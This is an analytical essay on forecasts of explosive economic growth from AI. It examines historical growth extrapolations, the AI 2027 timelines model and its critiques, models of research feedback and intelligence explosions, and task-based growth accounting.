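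Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plain-language account of the work, he points out that real inventions take time to spread and that resources can run out. When he added natural resources to a related model, the take-off used them up and output crashed. He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse.

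The model also predicts poorly in the two periods that matter most here. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, and actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also unexpectedly high, even though he updated the model each time. Since 1990, output has repeatedly been lower than expected. If output is to reach infinity in 28 years and *B* is 0.55, the economy should be growing by roughly 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year. If we start from that doubling instead of from the fitted curve, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and output would reach infinity around 2060.

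### Growth in jumps

Others see the long record as a few separate jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models the past two million years as three periods of ordinary exponential growth. In Hanson's preferred version, the economy doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. This version fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best curve that reaches infinity in finite time.

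Each of Hanson's periods grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another jump of similar size came, the economy would double every one to three weeks. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that this view implies slower growth than continuous acceleration would while the present period lasts, but possibly a much larger break when it ends.

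Two or three past jumps are very little to extrapolate from, and Hanson's dates for the next one range from 1976 to 2120, depending on which earlier period he uses as a guide. His preferred version also has a poor record on shorter periods. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it gives a 22-fold increase in output over the twentieth century, but output actually grew 37-fold. It also implies that growth after 2000 should have been climbing towards 12% a year, but the doubling time of output lengthened from about 15 years when Hanson wrote to 19.

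People have been extrapolating accelerating trends for more than a century. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams did it with coal, and the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did it with population, apparently as a joke.

| Extrapolation | Series | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Coal extraction, extended to human thought | 2025 or earlier |
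| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population over 2,000 years | Friday 13 November 2026 |
| Hanson, 2000 (a curve he rejected) | World output over two million years | 2004 |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 |

By December 2026, three of the four dates had passed, which is a good reason not to trust the timing. The idea that growth tends to accelerate could still be right, because growth can accelerate without becoming infinite.

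### Bad data and a single transition

The ancient data may not be good enough to fit any curve to. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the premodern figures and found most of them extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

A small error in the population estimates is enough to remove the acceleration before 1500. In Kremer's table, population grows 42-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1 and 2.5-fold in the 1,500 years after it. The later rate would give a 450-fold increase over 10,000 years, so growth seems to have sped up a good deal. But nobody knows the population of the ancient world to within a factor of 1.5, and the figure for AD 1 could have been 250 million instead of 170 million. Population would then have grown 62-fold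 in the earlier period and 1.7-fold in the later one. That later rate would give only a 34-fold increase over 10,000 years, which means growth would have slowed slightly.

Garfinkel also estimated the exponent *B* from population figures up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which means plain exponential growth, but also values that mean considerable acceleration. He put little weight on the result because the data were so bad.

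His alternative is that growth changed once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution, for reasons particular to that time. Farming economies got their energy from plants and muscle, goods and news travelled only as fast as wind and animals could carry them, and hardly anyone did organised research. Economic historians have detailed accounts of how this ended. In one, expanding trade raised English wages, and high wages alongside cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing. If an account like this is right, the modern rise in growth had its own causes, and there is no long-run law to extrapolate.

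The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for AD 1 were too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of jumps, and because growth kept speeding up after 1500, where the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. Neither can settle this with the existing data. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman and Davidson, took a middle position. In *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

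Garfinkel's criticism bears more on when growth might jump again than on whether another jump is plausible. He thought that even someone fully convinced of the jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50%, since growth has already jumped twice. Continuous acceleration suggests that the next big change is due within decades, but two jumps thousands of years apart, each with its own causes, provide very little evidence about when a third might come.

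### What population growth explains

Growth accelerated for millennia and then held steady for 150 years. Davidson's favoured explanation is that people started having fewer children. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Then families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, instead of more, which broke this feedback loop. In Kremer's fuller model, too, population growth declines above a certain income.

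An equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Kremer discusses, shows how steady growth could follow. Suppose that discoveries get harder to make as technology advances. With a constant population, technology then grows more and more slowly, and only a growing number of researchers can keep its growth rate up. If population grows at a rate *n*, technology growth settles at

*ψn* / (1 − *φ*)

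where *ψ* measures how much more people add to research, and *φ*, which is below one, measures how much existing technology helps or hinders the next discovery. Kremer's illustrative values are *ψ* = 1.2 and *φ* = 0.4. With population growth of 1% a year, technology grows by 1.2 × 1% / 0.6 = 2%. If population growth falls to half a per cent, technology growth falls to 1%, and with a constant population it eventually stops.

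Davidson thought models of this kind were about 75% likely to explain the modern record. If they do, the 2% trend is a poor guide to the rest of the century even without AI, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply and growth in output per person should slow with it. The same models allow explosive growth if AI could replace human researchers and workers, because output could then pay for more AI and restart the old feedback loop.

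This account fits both records, but economists devised it after seeing them, and the world has gone through only one such fall in birth rates. It also doesn't easily explain why American output per person kept growing at much the same pace while population growth dropped from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Ideas cross borders, so world population and the number of researchers probably matter more than the American birth rate. Still, Roodman is right that theory explains acceleration more easily than steady growth. In standard models, steady growth generally appears only when economists assume that technology or labour grows at a fixed rate.

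### Who carries the burden of proof

Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave a strong reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about a 50% chance by 2050, and 80% by 2100, of AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year. If growth were nearly certain to stay around 3% until 2100, those estimates would have to be wrong.

Part of Davidson's argument for explosive growth needs no theory. Even someone who distrusts every growth model knows that growth has risen greatly in the past, and 120 steady years are too few to rule out another rise. Davidson called this the ignorance story. The models add a mechanism by which AI could cause the rise. He also considered several objections, including that 30% growth is far outside anything observed, that no part of the economy shows signs of explosive growth, and that a few tasks that are hard to automate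 could hold back the rest. He found some of these partly convincing, and concluded that explosive growth this century was "plausible but far from certain". He thought stagnation was highly plausible too.

Davidson's argument gives much less support to a scenario like *AI 2027* than to the general idea of explosive growth. His question covered eight decades, and he said he would put more weight on the recent, steady record when predicting the near future. His reasons for not ruling out explosive growth by 2100 therefore don't automatically apply to 2030.

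In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky responded to the objection that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence by arguing that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than people think. He made part of this case in *This can't go on*, a post on Cold Takes. He argued there that present economic growth is close to the fastest in history and can't last another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would become about 10⁸⁶ times larger, and the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain that. Growth must at some point slow down, explode or collapse, so any future will include something unusual.

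The arithmetic is sound, but it gives little reason to expect steady growth to end in the next few decades. If we know only that it ends sometime in the next 10,000 years, and every year is equally likely, the chance that it ends in the next ten is 0.1%. Karnofsky needs the record of acceleration to argue for an earlier end, and the timing is the weakest part of that record.

The burden of proof also depends on the claim. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think AI will inevitably transform society from those who merely think it likely, and find that the first group has a formidable amount to prove. Someone who says only that explosive growth could happen this century has much less to prove. But a sceptic who says it can't happen also makes a strong claim, and needs more evidence than the steady growth trend since 1870.

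### Forecasts fitted to recent growth

Long-range economic forecasts attach probabilities to growth rates, so in principle they could establish how unlikely a break is. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) gives a median of 2.1% a year for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is normal, the middle 80% runs from 0.7% to 3.5% a year. Over ninety years, output per person would roughly double at the lower rate and grow about 22-fold at the higher one. Christensen and colleagues stress that their range is wider than existing forecasts implied.

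Growth averaging 30% until 2100 would be 25 standard deviations above the median, which is in effect impossible. A shorter burst is much less improbable, because the forecast is for a ninety-year average. Five years at 30% and 85 years at 2.1% average 3.5% a year, which is at the edge of the 80% range. Ten years at 30% would raise the average to 4.9%. That average is improbable but not absurd, since the normal distribution implies a chance of about 0.6% of exceeding it.

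The experts surely didn't have such bursts in mind. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report notes that the survey behind these forecasts showed participants growth data for 1900–2000 but nothing about the longer acceleration or advanced AI. The participants rated their own expertise at six out of ten. Nobody asked them about outcomes they thought less than 10% likely, so the thin tail comes from fitting a normal curve to answers about the middle of the range.

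Statistical forecasts rely on past data rather than anyone's imagination, so they depend heavily on the sample. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction*, developed a method for estimating ranges for average American growth over the next 10 to 75 years. The method lets average growth drift slowly, so its ranges allow for more uncertainty than a fixed trend would. However, it assumes that the changes in output from one period to the next are stationary, meaning that their average and their pattern of ups and downs stay the same over time. It uses past data to estimate how far growth tends to wander. If those data contain no change of regime, the method can't estimate how often one happens.

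Kremer's population table shows how badly a forecast based on past growth rates can fail. From 1000 to 1700, world population grew by an average of 0.12% a year, and the rates for single centuries had a standard deviation of about 0.10 percentage points. A forecaster in 1700 who fitted a normal distribution to those rates would have placed the growth of 1900–1990, which averaged 1.3% a year, about twelve standard deviations above the mean. The same method would have worked quite well for the seven centuries after 1000, because it works as long as the growth regime lasts, which it usually does.

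A fair probability therefore has to include the chance, *q*, that the regime changes:

P(explosive growth) = (1 − *q*) × P(explosive growth if the regime continues) + *q* × P(explosive growth if it changes)

A model fitted to recent data estimates the first part of this sum, which is practically zero, so nearly all the probability comes from the second part. If *q* is 10% and one change in five is explosive, the probability is 2%. If *q* is 50%, the probability is 10%, but the model fitted to recent data would be the same in both cases.

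The length of the record alone gives a crude estimate of *q*. If the present is a random moment in the lifetime of a regime that has lasted 150 years so far, the chance that it ends within the next *T* years is *T* / (150 + *T*). That gives about 3% for the next five years and 33% for the years to 2100, and both figures include slowdowns and collapses as well as explosions. The rule uses no information about AI, so evidence about the technology could greatly raise or lower the estimate.

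## Breaking one trend by continuing another

The evidence about AI that could raise or lower this estimate comes mostly from trends within the technology. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is most of today's world economy. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which makes this calculation, concedes that it is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. But the calculation shows how a forecaster can predict an enormous break from the trend in world output just by assuming that a different trend continues.

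Most scenarios in which AI transforms the world break one trend by continuing another. The author extends the trend in a driver, such as computing power, software efficiency or time horizon, then chooses the level at which AI becomes able to do something important and works out what would follow. The result is a huge break in output, even though the driver follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Critics who point to the break and defenders who point to the line are both right, so the argument has to be about the steps between the driver and the output.

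### From a driver to a date

Extending the driver itself takes judgement about how long the trend will last. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. The time-horizon data begin in 2019, so in late 2025 the rule implied that the trend would continue into the early 2030s. Growth in chip production, investment, energy and recruitment could all slow sooner.

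A well-built model can also have the wrong inputs. An earlier model by Tom Davidson predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated inputs the same model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Choosing the level of computing power that matters is even harder. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second the human brain performs, and predicted that computers would match it by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Cotra based her even odds by 2050 on the computing power needed to train a brain rather than run one.

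Forecasters can disagree just as much about time horizons. For *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose tasks that take a person a month and a half, while Lifland chose tasks that take ten years, 80 times as long.

The last step is to infer what would follow from reaching the chosen level. METR's tasks are mostly well specified, with a clear test of success, but researchers also have to decide which projects are worth doing and notice when one is going wrong. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kind of tasks METR uses. A system could have an infinite horizon and still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas. METR's tasks also stop at 16 hours of human work, so METR can't currently measure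 horizons anywhere near either forecaster's level.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a critique of the model Lifland and Jurkovic had used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler version of that model started in 2025 with a time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The first doubling took four and a half months. The forecasters gave a 45% chance to superexponential growth, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and most of the remaining probability to ordinary exponential growth.

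If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, the horizon after *t* months is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*))

where *H*₀ is the starting horizon. The exponent is negative, about −6.6 when *α* is 0.1, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at *t* = *T*/*α*, or 45 months.

The choice of curve matters more than the choice of level. The following times to reach each forecaster's level assume a working month of 167 hours and leave out any help that AI gives to AI research.

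| Horizon needed | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |

Requiring an 80-fold longer time horizon delays the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by less than eight months on the superexponential curve. It is hard to determine what horizon a superhuman coder needs, and the answer has almost no effect on the superexponential forecast only because that curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

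titotal objected that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting horizon at all. Someone who changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds still got a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues answered in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They argued that the speed of doubling should depend on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is a reasonable defence of the shape. It also means that the forecast relies heavily on knowing the present doubling time, which is hard to measure when the trend may be changing.

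The case for the superexponential curve was mostly conceptual. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The forecasters also thought that long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Planning, dividing up work and correcting mistakes matter in any project that lasts a year, so an AI that had learned these skills for one-year tasks might not have to learn much more to manage two-year tasks.

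titotal thought the opposite was at least as likely, because AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. The forecasters had also cited the faster growth of time horizons since 2024, but a recent speed-up fits many curves. In their reply they agreed that it was weak evidence. They nevertheless concluded that they should have given superexponential growth more weight than 45%, because they found the conceptual arguments stronger on reflection.

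The 11 data points METR had at the time couldn't settle the question. When titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, both fit almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other put the horizon at a few months. He then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story about which points to trust, and endorsed none of them.

| Assumption about time horizons | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
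|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's steady trend since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth soon levels off | Never | Never |

Mid-2026 has passed, and in August the AI Futures Project still did not expect fully automated coding soon. This counts against the two fastest curves. The other four would have been hard to tell apart for longer.

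### The write-up, the code and the corrections

Some of titotal's objections were about whether readers could tell what the model did. The case labelled "exponential" was also superexponential, because the code sped up progress as AI began to help with research. A more complicated version of the model was described as fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, to find when AI would match the best people. The simulation never used that fit; the forecasters entered their own dates, which they said the fit had informed. A graph that the team shared widely as the *AI 2027* trend came from neither version of the model. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%.

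The most consequential mistake was in the code for how much AI speeds up research. Lifland estimated a speed-up of 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of these numbers, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1. He had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. titotal found the mistake by running the model backwards. For 2022, the model gave a speed-up of 0.6, which means AI tools were slowing research down, but Jurkovic himself had estimated that they made it 3–30% faster.

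Correcting this bug moved the date by nine months. In total, the changes prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team paid each critic $500 and described corrections of this size as normal in a young field. They also argued that the alternative to a flawed model was intuition alone, and that 30% was still a serious chance.

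They are right that 30% is enough to make the scenario plausible. But the median wait, counted from publication in April 2025, had grown from 28 months to 55, and hardly any of that increase came from new facts about AI. The corrected superexponential curve matched past time horizons much better than the original, but the team said this was luck, because they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

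Their next model, released at the end of December 2025, changed the date again. Using the superexponential curve and median settings, the old model had a superhuman coder arriving in January 2027. The new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | About 2 years |
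| New estimates of various settings | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

Only 0.6 years of this came from time horizons growing more slowly than predicted under the old settings. The first change partly corrected a hidden assumption that software progress does not get harder as it advances. In the new model, progress does get harder, and this matters even more after AI has taken over the research.

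The choice of curve still mattered in the new model. In Kokotajlo's version, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the forecast for fully automated coding by five years, to 2034. If he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the forecast was 2030.

### Three anchors and one group of forecasters

The AI Futures Project's model depends on how much effective compute would produce an automated coder. Effective compute is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026 the group stopped relying on time horizons alone to estimate the compute required, and added estimates from coding uplift and from revenue.

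The group prefers uplift because it connects most clearly to the milestone. In a simple version of the method, the part of uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

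The starting figure is very uncertain. A METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Answers to an internal survey of Anthropic staff averaged about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives a date of spring 2029, and 4 gives autumn 2027.

The revenue method assumes that a leading company's revenue grows exponentially with the capability of its AI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. The forecaster must then guess how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power the company allots to customers, so it can rise without any improvement in the AI.

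Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. How much more confident he should be depends on what the methods have in common. Each method estimates only how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The same model then projects how fast effective compute will grow and how much AI will speed up research, so if that projection is wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction.

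Suppose the errors shared by all three methods have a standard deviation of three years, and the errors specific to each method have a standard deviation of two years. A single method then has a typical error of √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 years, and the average of all three has a typical error of √(3² + 2²/3) = 3.2 years. If none of the error were shared, averaging would reduce it to 2.1 years. Close agreement among the methods suggests that their specific errors are small, but it is not evidence that their shared errors are small.

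The forecasters also chose the settings, and they already had a good idea of when coding would be automated. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their choices. Lifland had also seen what the simple uplift model implied before he set his numbers for it. He and Kokotajlo still disagree about as much as before, despite sharing a model and evidence.

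The agreement between the methods is some evidence for the forecast, because revenue comes from customers who know nothing about time horizons, and the revenue method could have given a date in the 2040s. The evidence would be stronger if people with different expectations had set the numbers for each method without seeing the others, or if the group had fixed all its settings before the latest data came in. In November 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier again, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

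### When research feedback accelerates

All these methods estimate when coding will be automated. *AI 2027* also requires progress to become much faster afterwards, which depends on whether AI speeds up research enough to overcome the growing difficulty of making discoveries.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power, and let *S* be the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant, the usual equation, adapted from Jones's, is

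d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *S*^*λ*

The number *β* measures how quickly discoveries get harder to make. The number *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. If *λ* is 0.5, for example, twice as many researchers make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate some of one another's work and have to spend time coordinating. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = *S*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

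Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* is proportional to *A*, and

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

The growth rate therefore rises with *A* only if *λ*/*β* exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long as the one before. If the ratio is below 1, AI researchers still give progress a large boost when they arrive, but the growth rate declines from there. Roodman fitted the same equation to world output, with *B* in place of *λ* − *β*.

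Nobody can yet observe the ratio in fully automated research, so researchers infer it from human research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the growth of *S*^*λ* must have matched the growth of *A*^*β*. In that case, *λ*/*β* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses this method and collects estimates of both rates.

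Estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. The efficiency of training language models improves threefold a year according to one study, and 2.5-fold for the largest models and 1.5-fold for small ones according to another. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives ln 3 / ln 2 = 1.6 for the most favourable pair of estimates and ln 1.5 / ln 3 = 0.4 for the least favourable. Staff are only one part of research effort, and if the computing power used for experiments has grown faster than staff, total effort has too, and the ratio is lower.

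Direct estimates of the two numbers are no more decisive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, from the researcher Parker Whitfill. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so if the first takes a year, the whole infinite series of doublings takes a little over four years. But a *λ* of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord, like most people who use this equation, assumes *λ* can't be more than 1. With *λ* = 1 and the same *β*, the ratio is 0.99 and the growth rate very slowly declines.

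Experts who have studied whether software feedback alone could sustain acceleration give it roughly even odds. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2025, found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which puts the ratio above 1. Another Forethought piece, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, puts the chance that software feedback alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%.

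The AI Futures Project approached the question through research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In *AI 2027*'s model, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December 2025 model, with median settings and better taste as the only source of improvement, each doubling took 1.2 times as long as the one before, so progress didn't accelerate by itself, though it did in 38% of the simulations. By this estimate, better research taste alone could quite possibly produce the fast ending of *AI 2027*, but probably wouldn't.

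### Limits on the feedback

Even a ratio above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the equation assumes that improvement is continuous. A real AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time". If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so capability can't become infinite, however much each generation adds.

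Ord gives the example of computer-based researchers that repeatedly double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, their speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, their speed stays finite, but twelve doublings could still make them 4,096 times faster in a year. The length of the minimum matters a great deal, since a six-month minimum would let them get only four times faster in a year. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to include the time needed to train a new model in its simulations, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

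Adding researchers may also stop helping at some point. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) observes that no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, since they would have to test one change before making the next. AI researchers face similar limits, because some experiments depend on the results of others and a million researchers need separate tasks. If tools for dividing up research improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the standard condition still holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or automation may only raise the growth rate once. In Trammell's model, a ratio above 1 is necessary but not sufficient. Hardly anyone has measured how fast these tools improve.

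Computing power could be a tighter constraint. AI researchers need chips for their experiments, and better software increases their number without adding chips. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates this elasticity in two ways and gets opposite answers. One estimate is 2.58, which means labour can largely replace computing power. The other accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and is about −0.10, effectively zero, which means labour can't replace computing power at all.

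Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, effective research effort rises about 330-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 it only doubles, and with zero it doesn't rise at all. The fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027* is compatible with the highest value, but the two lower values rule it out unless AI also finds ways to learn much more from each experiment.

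The basic equation leaves out the possibility that AI researchers could get better as well as more numerous. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds it, but this makes the test stricter. In its model, progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability each pass their own threshold.

Feedback from outside software works in the other direction, because AI can also help design better chips and build more of them, and a more productive economy can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these effects in a model where progress in each field of research raises productivity in others. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns, even if software feedback alone would not. In a simulation based on recent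 AI trends, automating all software research and 5% of work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, though the wider economy has its own bottlenecks.

These additional sources of feedback help slower scenarios more than fast ones, because designing a chip or building a factory takes much longer than changing a program. Forethought gives a 65% chance that better chip technology could sustain acceleration by itself, and an 80% chance that growing chip production could. A scenario that allows ten years for the break can draw on all three kinds of feedback. *AI 2027* goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, so it has to rely almost entirely on software, which Forethought considers the least likely of the three to be enough.

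## Whether the scenario's economy adds up

Even if AI research accelerates exactly as a scenario describes, its author still has to explain how better software makes the world richer. A reader can check this step with an economic growth model. The reader takes from the scenario how much work AI does by each date, how much people invest and how fast the change happens, enters these numbers into the model, and compares the economic output it calculates with the scenario's figure. This check assumes that AI will be able to do the work and tests only whether the claimed output would follow.

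### Growth accounting

The simplest version of the check needs one equation:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth)

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) assume that without AI the American economy would grow by 1% + (0.4 × 2%) + (0.6 × 0.33%) = 2% a year. The first 1% is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is whatever output growth remains after counting the extra capital and labour. Capital, which means machines, buildings and other equipment, including data centres, grows by 2%, and labour grows by 0.33%. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are the shares of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers.

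Suppose a scenario has output growing by 30% in a single year. If TFP and labour grew as usual, capital would have to grow by (30 − 1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 72%. In the same model, the capital stock is worth about three and a half years of GDP, and 5% of it wears out each year, so 72% growth would require investment of 2.7 times GDP. A country that invested half its GDP, about twice the normal share, would add 9% to its capital. That would contribute less than four percentage points of growth, and TFP would have to supply another 26.

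For growth to go from ordinary to explosive, almost all of the increase therefore has to come from TFP, which would need to grow about 26 times faster than normal. Growth accounting can't show whether AI could achieve that, because it measures TFP only as the growth left over after counting inputs. The shares also change when machines take over work that people used to do. Economists deal with both problems by dividing the economy into tasks.

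### Tasks and bottlenecks

In a task-based model, output depends on many tasks, each of which people or machines can perform. If *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one, the scarce tasks limit output, however plentiful the others become. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

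The case of *σ* = 0.5 is easy to work out by hand, because total output *Y* is then the harmonic mean of the amounts *y* of each task. This means that 1/*Y* is the average of 1/*y*. In an economy with no capital, 100 workers and ten equally important tasks, ten workers do each task, so *y* is 10 for every task and *Y* is also 10.

AI then learns to do five of the tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, so 1/*y* is zero for those five. If the other five tasks keep the same workers, the average of 1/*y* falls from 1/10 to 1/20, and output doubles. If the 50 displaced workers move to the remaining five tasks, each of those has 20 workers, the average falls to 1/40, and output is four times its original level. Output can't rise any further, however good AI becomes at its five tasks. If AI takes over nine tasks and all 100 workers move to the tenth, output rises to 100 times its original level.

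For any *σ* below one, making a share *s* of tasks costless in this kind of economy multiplies output by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(1−*σ*))

| Share of tasks that become costless | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 4.2 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 27 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

A scenario in which AI automates half of all work and output rises tenfold is impossible at *σ* = 0.5 but quite modest at 0.75. As *σ* approaches one, the limit on output disappears.

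By the same formula, output can grow by 30% a year only if AI makes at least 12% of the remaining human tasks costless every year at *σ* = 0.5, or 17% at *σ* = 0.3. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use *σ* = 0.3 and start their simulations with machines taking over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year, based on American business as a whole, or 4%, based on the computer industry. Growth of 30% a year would therefore need automation at about ten times the first rate and four times the second.

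In a real economy, *s* should be a share of costs, since some tasks matter far more than others. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% at *σ* = 0.5, and by less at 0.3. If AI did a third of the economy's work for free, the gain at *σ* = 0.3 would be a little under a fifth. But this assumes nobody moves to other work. If all the freed workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks, the gain would be almost 80%, so a critic who leaves out reallocation can make a story look much less plausible than it is.

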